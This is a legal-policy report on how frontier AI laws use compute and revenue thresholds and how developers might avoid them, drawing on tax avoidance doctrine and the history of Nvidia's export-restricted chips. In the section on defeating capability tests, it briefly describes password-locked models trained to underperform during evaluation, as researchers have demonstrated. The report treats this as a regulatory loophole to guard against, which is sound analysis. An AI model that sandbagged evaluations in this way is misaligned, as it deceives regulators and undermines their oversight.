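# Anti-evasion clauses and substance-over-form tests for AI law

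## AI thresholds and the idea of looking past legal form

An anti-evasion clause forbids or cancels arrangements made to escape a statute. These clauses are common in tax law and financial regulation because both fields rely on fixed categories and numbers, and people with money at stake learn to arrange their affairs around them. Suppose a country taxes dividends but not loans. Sooner or later, a company will pay its owner through a "loan" that nobody expects the owner to repay. A substance-over-form test applies the law to what an arrangement does, whatever its label or legal structure. Under this test, the payment is a dividend and the owner owes the tax.

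Laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, are open to the same treatment. They apply above a fixed threshold, such as 10^26 computing operations or $500 million in revenue. Meeting the statutory definition of a covered model or covered developer brings duties such as publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents. Falling just short brings lighter duties or none. The developer decides how much computing to use, in how many stages and in which company's name, so it has considerable control over whether it crosses the threshold.

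### Why legislators count computing operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the *George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares it to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's FLOP per second to the car's speed. The usual American threshold is 10^26 FLOP. One chip sustaining 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach it, while 30,000 such chips would need 39 days.

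Most of that work has traditionally gone into pre-training, the long first run over a broad body of data. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, on narrower data or on feedback, to sharpen or add abilities. Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it acquires similar abilities. Both matter here because they can add a lot of ability with comparatively few FLOP.

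The case for compute as a legal trigger rests on scaling laws, which researchers have measured across many training runs. As training compute rises, together with data and model size, a model's prediction error falls smoothly. Practical abilities also improve, but less evenly. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could barely add or multiply, and competence appeared rather suddenly at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Compute is therefore a rough guide to what a model can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds several practical advantages: every model needs compute for training, developers can estimate the amount before a run, regulators can check it afterwards, and it is so expensive that a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small firms.

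A developer who can estimate a model's training compute in advance can also plan to stay below the threshold. If the design calls for 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, the developer may find that 0.99 × 10^26 is enough.

There is also no agreed standard for what counts as training compute. Estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, but the EU's AI Act includes everything done to enhance the model before release, and names fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data as examples. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to generate its training data with an older model, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 under the EU method but 9 × 10^25 if only training runs count. Under an American-style threshold, that difference decides whether the law applies.

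A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective over time even if nobody tries to avoid it. According to research the article cites, better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling the compute budget about every nine months. If that pace holds, a level of ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about thirty months. The article recommends treating the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and giving somebody the power to update it.

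### Who the laws cover at the end of 2026

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, set the American pattern. It applies to a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Whoever trains such a model is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" has heavier duties and is one whose annual revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is controlled by the same party.

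Those definitions already prevent some avoidance. A developer gains nothing by stopping a run at 6 × 10^25 operations, calling the result a finished model and then applying another 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, because later training counts toward the total. Booking sales in a sister company doesn't help either, since affiliates' revenue is included.

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, confirms that the act's compute and revenue figures now match California's. The amendment that aligned them also removed earlier wording on distilled models. This report discusses that removal later, under capability-equivalent models.

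Illinois followed California and New York. Its legislature passed Senate Bill 315 in May 2026 (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, June 2026), and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists it with the other two states' laws among those enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement California's SB 53, describes the New York and Illinois frameworks as inspired by California's. It also lists "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the choices California still has to make during implementation. So even in California, which has the oldest of these statutes, the numerical threshold in the definition has not settled which companies the law covers.

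The EU's AI Act, by contrast, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The legal test is capability, so the provider may argue that its model lacks those capabilities, and the European Commission may designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

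### The federal bill and what it leaves out

No federal statute of this kind is in force in the United States. The nearest candidate is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. Its lead sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors, and the House referred it to two committees. They had earlier released a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that in August one of the cosponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on keeping models contained. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action after the referral. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends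 in January 2027, it lapses and must be reintroduced.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the 10^26 threshold and, like California's law, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers that cross the threshold are in the bottom tier unless they qualify for one of two higher tiers, which are based on revenue and AI development spending, measured with affiliates over the preceding 36 months. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. A "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Franklin, another cosponsor, defended the link to research spending as a way to spare smaller innovators. But a developer must meet both conditions of a tier to be in it, so a laboratory that spends $3 billion on a frontier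 model and sells almost nothing stays in the bottom tier. There it must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but it needs no safety framework or audit.

The bill has no general anti-evasion clause. It does have fragments of one, and a drafter can learn from where they sit.

The best of these provisions is in the definition of development spending, which counts the money whether the company records it as an immediate expense, as a long-term asset, or in any other usual way. This is a small substance-over-form test that stops a company from reducing its counted spending through its choice of accounting treatment.

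The definition of "affiliate" is much weaker. It covers a company that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another "through an intermediary". American securities rules use a longer formula, "directly, or indirectly through one or more intermediaries", and the bill seems to have dropped the part about direct control. Under a literal reading, a subsidiary that its parent owns directly is not an affiliate. A court might well read direct control back in, but a company trying to avoid the law could argue for the literal reading.

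The strongest language is in section 8, on emergency orders. If the Secretary of Commerce suspends a model as an imminent catastrophic risk, the order binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. The order still applies if the model is fine-tuned, pruned or merged with another model. It also covers later models trained "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs, including by distillation. The drafters therefore knew how to write against avoidance, but they used that language to protect orders against models already covered and did not give the threshold the same protection.

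The FRONTIER Act would require the official who runs the scheme to review the thresholds at least every two years and to take algorithmic efficiency into account, but the official could only raise them. Efficiency gains are the main reason to lower a compute threshold, and lowering one would take a new act of Congress. The bill would also block state laws that impose new duties on AI developers in the same areas. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as targets. For this purpose "developer" includes anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, which covers far more companies than the bill itself regulates. A developer that stayed below the federal threshold would therefore escape the state duties as well, which would increase the reward for avoidance.

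### Avoidance, evasion and "avoision"

Tax lawyers distinguish avoidance from evasion. Avoidance is arranging one's affairs within the letter of a rule so that it does not apply, contrary to its purpose. Evasion is conduct that the law forbids because it defeats a rule. Under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a developer whose logs show 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP but who reports 0.9 × 10^26 to the regulator is evading. A developer who stops training at 0.99 × 10^26 solely because of the statute is avoiding. A developer who trains a small model because customers want one is doing neither, and no clause should burden that developer.

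The legislature partly determines the line between avoidance and evasion. An anti-evasion clause turns some avoidance into evasion, so a training plan that was lawful before the clause took effect can violate the law afterward. This is a reason to draft such clauses carefully, since they penalize conduct that nothing else in the statute prohibits.

Some conduct falls between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, and nobody knows its status until a court rules. The British economist Arthur Seldon named it "avoision" in the 1970s, combining the two words, and the term has spread from tax to other fields. AI law already offers examples. Two sister companies could each train a model with 7 × 10^25 operations, keep honest records and hide nothing. Their parent could then merge the two sets of weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, into one stronger model. It is unclear whether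 anyone would then have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

The federal bill supports arguments on both sides. Its definition of a frontier model counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other substantial modification", and merging sounds like a substantial modification. But the bill defines that phrase as a significant change in how a *frontier* model is deployed, and neither model was a frontier model before the merger. The regulator's position is weaker still because section 8 mentions merging by name and the threshold definition does not, so the developer's lawyer will argue that Congress left it out on purpose.

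### Fixed numbers and purpose tests

The choice between a numerical threshold and a test that looks past legal form is an instance of the older choice between rules and standards. A rule fixes its content in advance, for example by applying duties above 10^26 FLOP. A standard states a goal or a quality and leaves the content to whoever applies it later, as in "a model that poses catastrophic risk" or "an arrangement with no business purpose". (A business purpose is a reason for an arrangement other than the tax or regulatory result it produces.) Louis Kaplow, a scholar of law and economics, explained in 1992 that rules take more work to write, because somebody has to settle the details beforehand, but less work to apply. With standards, that work is done later, case by case.

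Numerical thresholds are also easier to design around than purpose tests, because developers know exactly where the limit is. The uncertainty that makes a purpose test hard to avoid also affects honest developers. A developer about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run can fairly expect to know beforehand which duties will follow, but under a purpose test alone, those duties depend on a regulator's later opinion.

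On Kaplow's reasoning, rules are worth the effort of writing when the same situation comes up thousands of times, as with income tax returns. Franklin's statement refers to only a "handful of companies" in frontier AI, so a regulator could examine each arrangement closely. This seems to strengthen the case for standards in AI law more than in tax. However, the regulator would need staff who can understand a training plan, and each mistaken ruling would matter more with so few cases.

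Most mature systems use both a numerical threshold and a standard. The threshold decides ordinary cases, and the standard covers arrangements designed to evade the threshold. The EU's presumption already works this way, with a numerical threshold backed by a capability test.

Tax and financial law offer five families of tools for that second layer, and the two sister companies show how four of them differ. Under a purpose test, a regulator or court would disregard the split if the only reason for it was to keep training below 10^26. An aggregation rule, which adds together separate steps or entities before comparing them with a threshold, would ignore motive and sum the two runs to 1.4 × 10^26. A named prohibition would describe and ban a specific manoeuvre in the statute, such as dividing a training run between companies to stay under the limit. It would give developers the clearest warning,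 but it would not cover manoeuvres the statute does not describe. Attribution between companies would treat what one member of a corporate group does as the act of another, so the parent could not claim that it trained nothing.

An equivalence clause covers the merged model if it performs like a covered model, however it was made. The regulator does not have to prove a motive or reconstruct a training run, but it does need a performance test that both sides will accept.

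## Listing the avoidance a clause must catch

A drafter needs to list the ways of avoiding an AI threshold before choosing a legal tool, because a clause written against one kind of avoidance can miss another completely. These methods are either technical or organisational. Technical methods reach a given level of ability with less counted training compute, for example by distilling a stronger model. Organisational methods keep the model the same but change the facts around it: which company trains it, how much revenue that company books, which country the company operates in, and whether anybody outside the company uses the model.

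### The same ability from less training compute

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) gives the most detailed estimates for the technical routes. It examines four techniques under the EU's 10^25 threshold and under the 10^26 reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation doesn't affect the estimates, and the state laws have since adopted the same 10^26 threshold. A bigger limitation, which Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge, is that the figures are rough because they rest on experiments that other researchers ran for other reasons.

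Fine-tuning normally takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training, and it is very common. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. No regulator could track all of this activity, so Pistillo and Villalobos looked for the point at which fine-tuning becomes retraining under another name. They chose the smallest amount of extra compute that produces a detectable improvement. They calculated it with the scaling law in DeepMind's 2022 *Chinchilla* paper, where prediction error falls roughly as compute to the power of −0.15. The error varies by about 1% by chance, so they required a 2% fall to count as a real improvement. That takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the original compute, and they rounded the extra 14.4% up to 15%.

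The result is less certain than it looks. The formula assumes that compute can reduce all of the error, but the *Chinchilla* equation includes a constant that no amount of compute removes. With that constant included, reducing the error by 2% takes much more than 15% extra compute. In the other direction, Pistillo and Villalobos cite UL2R, a fine-tuning method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with between 0.1% and 1% of the original compute. The 15% figure does have the practical merit of sparing small firms. If a 10^26 run costs about $100 million, fine-tuning at that level costs $15 million. California's law and the federal bill set no such minimum and count the developer's later fine-tuning from the first operation.

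Model reuse can save more compute. Besides distillation, it includes kickstarting, in which a trained system demonstrates a task to a new one that may surpass it, and reincarnation, in which reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) builds on the work of earlier systems. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at up to tenfold, based on several examples. A kickstarted system needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match one trained from scratch. Reincarnated systems needed 10 to 15 times less compute to equal their predecessors. Orca, a small language model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute.

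Several of their other examples concern size, though. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than BERT, the Google language model it came from, but the difference in size is a poor guide to how much compute either took to train. They then assume that a tenfold reduction in size means a tenfold reduction in compute. The one direct comparison they plot, from a study of distilled language models, shows the best of these matching ordinary models with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5.

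Suppose a developer wants a model as capable as one that takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train from scratch, twice the American threshold. If the tenfold figure is right, training the new model by learning from an existing one takes only 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. If the true factor is 2.5, it takes 8 × 10^25, which is still below the threshold. The disputed size of the saving therefore matters much less for a model just above the threshold than for one at 9 × 10^26, which only the tenfold saving would bring under.

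In model expansion, the developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and trains the enlarged version. Pistillo and Villalobos report compute savings of 20% to 76% compared with training the large model from scratch. The highest figure comes from an image-recognition model. The same method saved 60% on a small GPT-style language model and 39% on BERT-Base, which has roughly 110 million parameters. Those models are tiny by current standards, so a drafter shouldn't assume that the percentages hold at 10^26 operations. The savings don't come from leaving out the compute used to train the small starting model, which was only about 1% of the total in the experiment they plot. A rule that adds up compute across all stages of training covers an expansion whose stages are each below the threshold but together exceed it, though not one whose total stays below the threshold because the technique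 saved enough compute.

### Moving the work from training to use

A model also uses compute, called inference compute, each time it answers a question. A developer can increase it by having the model produce many answers and keep the best, or reason for longer before answering. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer who uses 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can get the same performance with about 100 times less training compute. Beyond that, gains in most abilities level off, but in mathematics and programming, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute makes up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute.

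For a model of 10^24 FLOP, the usual figure is about 10^11 FLOP per token, a token being a word or part of one. Raising that to 10^14 would give performance like that of a 10^26 model. (The authors' own worked example goes up to 10^15 and calls the increase three orders of magnitude; it is four.)

A developer pays for training once but for inference with every request, so replacing training with inference makes little financial sense for a chatbot with a hundred million users. It makes more sense for a company that sells a few very valuable answers, say in drug design or the search for software flaws. Some of the uses that worry legislators most also involve a small number of valuable answers.

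These estimates predate most reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher, has since used benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models to compare the gains from adding compute to this training with the gains from adding it to inference. He found that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Developers could make such large increases at first because they started from a very low base. Ord expects that further increases on this scale will soon become impractical, and that most further gains from reinforcement learning will require models to reason for longer when they are used.

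American-style thresholds count reinforcement learning but not inference. If Ord is right, ability will grow mainly through inference, so these thresholds will miss most of the growth even if no developer is trying to avoid the law. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* warns that rapid growth of inference in deployment could undermine measures based on training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of compute rules, found no regime that attaches a duty to inference. It also suggests that 10^24 FLOP of training plus heavy inference may match 10^26, but this shouldn't count as separate confirmation of Pistillo and Villalobos, because the survey cites them. Ord's ratio compares two ways of using compute, and it can't be used to discount a 10^26 threshold because a model's inference budget can vary between customers.

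### Changing the company, the country or the release

Developers can also avoid duties by organisational means, which require no machine learning. Moving sales to an affiliate does not help them under the American laws, but affiliation depends on control, and two companies can cooperate closely by contract without either controlling the other. Suppose a laboratory licenses its model to an independent cloud company for $400 million a year, and the cloud company sells access to customers for $2 billion. The laboratory's revenue stays under $500 million, so it avoids the heavier duties of a large developer even though its model is as widely used as a competitor's.

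*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives a fuller inventory for the EU's AI Act. It covers "avoision", counting only behaviour that complies with the letter of the act, defeats its purpose and saves the company money. It sorts this behaviour into three tiers by how much of the act the company avoids. In the first tier, the company avoids the whole act by staying outside its scope. In the second, it avoids all or part of the act by fitting an exemption. In the third, it avoids only the stricter duties by falling into a lighter category.

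Moving abroad belongs in the tier on scope. The act covers a foreign provider that places its system on the EU market or whose system's output is used there, so relocating the servers isn't enough to avoid it. A company might instead have an employee outside the EU read the AI's output and make the decision that affects people in Europe, and would then argue that a human decision, not an AI output, had entered the EU. According to one of the act's recitals, the rule on outputs is meant to prevent circumvention. That would help a regulator answer the argument, but the recital doesn't specify how much a human must contribute before the result no longer counts as AI output.

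Google made a similar claim when it was sued under Illinois's biometric data law, arguing that the relevant conduct had happened on remote servers. The district court refused to dismiss the case and looked instead at the origin of the photographs, which Illinois residents had taken and uploaded through an Illinois internet address.

The exemptions cover scientific research and open-source releases. Yew and colleagues point out that the research exemption doesn't clearly exclude commercial research and development, so a company could classify a project as research while knowing that its data or models would probably be used in products. They compare this to Japan's use of a scientific exemption from whaling limits to kill about 330 whales a year.

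Distillation makes it more attractive to keep a model in-house. Pistillo and Villalobos describe an "incognito" teacher, a model that the developer trains above the threshold but never releases, selling only a smaller student. If distillation reduced the compute needed tenfold, a teacher of 5 × 10^25 FLOP could yield a comparable student at 5 × 10^24, half the EU threshold. The American statutes handle this case better because training a covered model makes a company a frontier developer whether or not it releases anything. But the regulator still has to know that the teacher exists, and duties that apply to each covered model wouldn't extend to the student unless the statute also covered distilled models.

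The tier on categories includes the compute-saving techniques, which Yew and colleagues call "FLOP-gaming". They add decentralised training, which spreads the work over many devices, some of them out of the developer's reach. This makes the total compute hard to measure and gives the developer a plausible excuse for not knowing that it passed 10^25 FLOP. They also describe ways to defeat a capability test. A developer can choose benchmarks on which its model looks ordinary, or train the model to underperform unless the user enters a password, as researchers have done in experiments with GPT-4 and Claude. Volkswagen's "defeat devices" worked on the same principle, cutting a car's emissions only during official tests. A drafter who adds a capability test to catch compute-saving techniques has to list these ways of defeating the test as well.

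Yew and colleagues found little documentation of avoision under the AI Act and relied largely on precedents from other fields. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence of good behaviour. Their paper came out in June 2025, shortly before the act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, so there had been little to avoid, and any avoidance could have gone undetected. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the jurisdictions it compared all relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves. None had an independent technical means of checking those figures, or of finding out whether a developer had got around a threshold by distillation, fine-tuning or dividing a run across reporting boundaries.

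### Nvidia's chips for China

AI hardware has a far better documented case. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Its test combined processing power with the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and the limit for that speed was 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 ran at exactly 600. Within weeks Chinese suppliers were offering the A800, which ran at 400, as Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls* reported. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" (Euronews, 2022). The H800 was the equivalent version of the newer H100. Nvidia had a strong reason to act quickly, because it had estimated that the first restrictions put $400 million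 a quarter in Chinese sales at risk (Fortune, 2023).

All of this was legal. Data speed was a reasonable measure, because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly. But it was also the feature that Nvidia could reduce with the least harm to its customers. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, BIS concluded that the new chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

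BIS changed the test on 17 October 2023, about eleven months after the A800 became public. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* announced that BIS was dropping data speed as a criterion. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its total processing performance, a score based on operations per second, reached 4,800. It also needed one if it scored at least 1,600 and its performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, was at least 5.92. Without the density test, buyers could have avoided the 4,800 limit by buying more, smaller chips. Officials said the revised rule would cover the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily. Exporters of chips just below the limits had to notify the government, which then had 25 days to object.

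TweakTown reported that Nvidia had again redesigned its chips, fitting three more, the H20, L20 and L2, to the stricter limits. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo then warned chip companies that if they designed around a particular "cut line" to enable Chinese AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day" (Fortune, 2023). She was threatening to restrict chips based on the purpose of their design, although her rules still used numerical limits.

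BIS's 2023 changes also dealt with organisational routes by requiring a licence for controlled chips going to a company anywhere in the world if its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, were in China or another country under a US arms embargo. CSET noted then that those companies could still rent the same chips from cloud providers based elsewhere. An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses that gap, and BIS (2026) describes its aim as preventing circumvention through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule covers data centres giving such companies access to more than 12 million points of processing performance, roughly 760 H100s. The rule adds together the capacity of linked sites, and it also applies if the operator changes the use of the chips after buying them.

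Meanwhile, in January 2026, the US government began to consider licences for the H200, a chip from the same Hopper family as the H100. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, which could then lawfully buy a better chip than the one Nvidia had slowed down for them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping, without explaining why. By then Beijing had restricted imports of the H200. Because both governments changed what they wanted, the episode can't show whether tighter definitions would have held in the long run.

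The A800 case shows the value of letting a regulator amend its own test. BIS replaced a bad measure in about a year without new legislation, though Nvidia was free to sell the A800 to China for most of that time. The official in charge of the FRONTIER Act could only raise the compute threshold, and so would be unable to respond in the same way if many distilled models appeared.

### Efficiency looks the same as avoidance

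Nvidia's motive was easy to establish. The A800 was an A100 with a slower connection, which nobody wants for its own sake, and Nvidia made it for a single market and described it by reference to the rule. Motive is harder to establish for AI models that need little training compute, because customers want them for being faster and costing less to run.

Developers were making such models before any American statute gave them a legal reason to. The blogger tmychow estimates in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* that leading models of mid-2024, such as GPT-4o, were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4 and performed as well or better. Better data and improved fine-tuning made this possible, and developers did it to save money. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes laboratories spending heavily on experiments to find efficient training methods, partly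 to avoid wasting money on a long training run that uses a poor method.

GPT-5 is the most useful example for a drafter. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training than for GPT-4.5's because it was focusing on post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, before California enacted SB 53, but a regulator who saw only the two compute totals might suspect that the company had trimmed the model to fit a threshold. Epoch AI also thinks that the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. If so, a measure of development spending would have risen while the measure of training compute fell. The federal bill's spending test wouldn't help, since it applies only to developers already over the compute threshold.

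So a developer's motive can't be inferred from a low compute figure. Two developers can each stop at 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP, one because the budget ran out and the other because its lawyers advised it, and their training logs will be identical. Evidence of motive has to come from elsewhere. For each route, the table lists an innocent explanation and a fact that would count against it. None of these facts is conclusive. For example, a developer may hold back a large teacher model simply because it is too expensive to serve.

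| Route | Ordinary reason | Fact that would raise suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a run just below the threshold | The budget is spent or improvement has slowed | Error is still falling quickly and the reserved chips stand idle |
| Distilling a stronger model | Customers want a cheap, fast product | The developer could sell the stronger model at a profit but hides it |
| Expanding an older model | The earlier training would otherwise go to waste | Two companies under one owner each train a stage and share all their staff |
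| Using more inference compute | Hard problems need longer reasoning | Serving costs far exceed the price of a longer training run |
| Licensing sales to a partner | The partner already has the customers | The laboratory bears the partner's losses and collects its profits |
| Training abroad | Electricity is cheaper | The same team directs the run from home, at higher cost |
| Keeping a model in-house | Research or security | Paying customers receive its work through employees |

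Most of the suspicious facts involve a developer giving up money, quality or convenience and gaining only freedom from the statute. Distillation is the hardest route to judge this way, because its benefits usually cover its cost. The best evidence of avoidance there would be a change of plan. If a developer's March budget provides for a 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP run, and its June budget replaces that with distillation at 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP for the same money and target performance, the developer should be able to explain the change.

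## Testing purpose and effect: the US economic substance doctrine

Two budgets written three months apart can show why a developer changed its plans, but the reason matters legally only if the law tests for purpose. American tax law does so through the economic substance doctrine, which lets a court refuse a tax benefit even when a transaction complies with the text of the tax code. The taxpayer loses the benefit if the transaction doesn't meaningfully change their economic position, apart from tax, or has no substantial purpose besides saving tax. Judges developed the doctrine from 1935, and Congress added it to the code in 2010. Two recent decisions differ on when it applies, and anyone writing a similar test for AI will face the same question.

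### Evelyn Gregory's short-lived company

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell those shares and keep the money, but if United Mortgage sold them and passed her the proceeds, she would owe tax on a dividend. Instead, as Freeman Law's *Gregory v. Helvering* recounts, United Mortgage formed a new company, Averill, on 18 September. Three days later it transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all its shares to Gregory. The tax code let shareholders receive shares tax-free in a corporate "reorganization", and this transfer fitted the definition. Within days Averill dissolved and handed the Monitor shares to Gregory, who sold them immediately and expected to owe only the lower tax on a capital gain.

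Gregory lost, though not for wanting to save tax. The appeals court held that "it is of no consequence that it was all an elaborate scheme" if she had done what the statute intended (quoted in *Tax Planning in the Economic Substance Era*, 2023). The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that ruling in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), while accepting that people may reduce their taxes by lawful means. But a reorganization meant rearranging a business, and Averill had never done any business or been meant to. Once the court ignored Averill, the transaction was just a company passing shares to its owner, which is a dividend.

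The court did not have to imagine a transaction that never happened. It removed an empty step and taxed what was left.

### Why the courts split

Averill changed nothing and served no purpose except saving tax, so the case didn't settle what happens when only one of those is true. For example, an investor may sincerely hope to profit from a scheme that cannot make money, or may buy a factory purely for the tax deductions and then run it for twenty years.

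In *Frank Lyon*, a 1978 case about a bank that sold its headquarters and leased it back, the Supreme Court upheld the deal because it had economic substance, "business or regulatory realities" encouraged it, and it involved considerations other than tax. The court didn't specify which of these were required. Judge Jones (2025), in *Patel v. Commissioner*, describes how the appeals courts then divided. Some, including the Fifth Circuit, required both a real effect and a non-tax purpose. Others accepted either one, and a third group weighed both among other factors without a fixed test, so whether a tax shelter succeeded could depend on which part of the country the case was heard in.

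In 2004 a trial court questioned whether judges could use the doctrine at all against a taxpayer who had complied with the code, since writing tax law is Congress's job. A higher court vacated that decision, but the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026) cites it as part of the reason Congress codified the doctrine in section 7701(o).

### What section 7701(o) requires

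Section 7701(o) applies only to a transaction "to which the economic substance doctrine is relevant". This condition exists because the tax code contains many benefits that Congress wants people to pursue. For example, companies buy clean energy tax credits to save tax, and Congress created the credits to offer that saving. The section doesn't define relevance, however. Courts must decide it as if Congress had never enacted the section, but before 2010 no court had used the word "relevant" in this sense.

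If the doctrine is relevant, the taxpayer must pass both an effect test and a purpose test. Under the effect test, the transaction must change the taxpayer's economic position "in a meaningful way (apart from Federal income tax effects)". Courts look for real money changing hands, or a realistic chance that it will. Money that travels in a circle among related companies doesn't count. Under the purpose test, the taxpayer must have a "substantial purpose" for the transaction apart from its federal income tax effects, though a company may also want the tax saving. A "transaction" includes a series of transactions, so a court can judge a plan as a whole.

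Taxpayers often try to meet both tests by claiming that they hoped to make a profit. The New York State Bar Association Tax Section's *Report on Codification of the Economic Substance Doctrine* (2011) notes that the statute sets a standard for such claims. A court may count the potential for profit only if the present value of the expected pre-tax profit is substantial compared with the present value of the expected net tax benefits. Present value is what a future sum is worth today. Fees are deducted when calculating the profit. The statute does not set a percentage for "substantial".

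Suppose a company puts $10 million into a partnership that will return $10.7 million in a year, and pays $150,000 in fees now. The partnership allocates a paper loss of $20 million to the company and the matching gain to a foreign partner who owes no US tax. At a 21% tax rate, the loss saves the company $4.2 million.

With a 5% discount rate, the $10.7 million is worth $10.19 million today. Subtracting the investment and fees leaves an expected profit of about $40,000. The tax saving is worth $4 million today, a hundred times as much, so the court would ignore the profit. (Tax on the real profit would reduce the $4 million slightly.) The company could point to some other real change, such as access to a new market. If it can't, it fails the effect test and loses the deduction. If the expected profit were $2 million, half the tax saving, the company would have a serious argument.

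The penalty for failing is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the relevant facts with the return. In the example, that adds $840,000 or $1.68 million to the $4.2 million. *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention* (Preng, Webber and Vasquez, 2026) explains that these are strict-liability penalties, so good faith is generally no defence. It still advises companies to record their business reasons for a transaction at the time, because those records can help show that it had substance.

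### A doctor who insured himself

*Patel* was the Tax Court's first opportunity to decide when the codified doctrine applies. Sunil Patel, a Texas eye surgeon, owned a surgery practice and two clinical research companies. He formed two "microcaptives", small insurance companies that insure their owner's other businesses. His businesses deducted the premiums they paid. The insurers owed no tax on those premiums because an insurer whose annual premiums stay below a limit ($1.2 million for most of the years in dispute) can elect to pay tax only on its investment income.

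The evidence against Patel was unusually strong. Over those years the businesses paid the microcaptives just over $4.5 million. They also kept their commercial insurance, which covered many of the same risks for between $68,000 and $106,000 a year. The actuary changed the premiums when asked, and Patel's assistant emailed to find out "what the max is that we can pay into the captive". Patel said a malpractice incident was one reason he wanted his own insurer, yet he left his malpractice cover with a commercial company. The microcaptives put 51% of their premiums into a reinsurance pool and got much of the money back within a year.

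The Tax Court had already disallowed the deductions in 2024 because the policies weren't insurance, so only the penalties remained to be decided. On 12 November 2025 it held that whether the doctrine is relevant is a separate question, to be decided before the effect and purpose tests. Judge Jones reasoned that the word "relevant" would otherwise add nothing to the statute. To decide relevance, the court looked at what earlier courts had done with similar transactions. They had often applied the doctrine to insurance, as in a 1995 case in which a company routed premiums through a thinly funded subsidiary in Bermuda.

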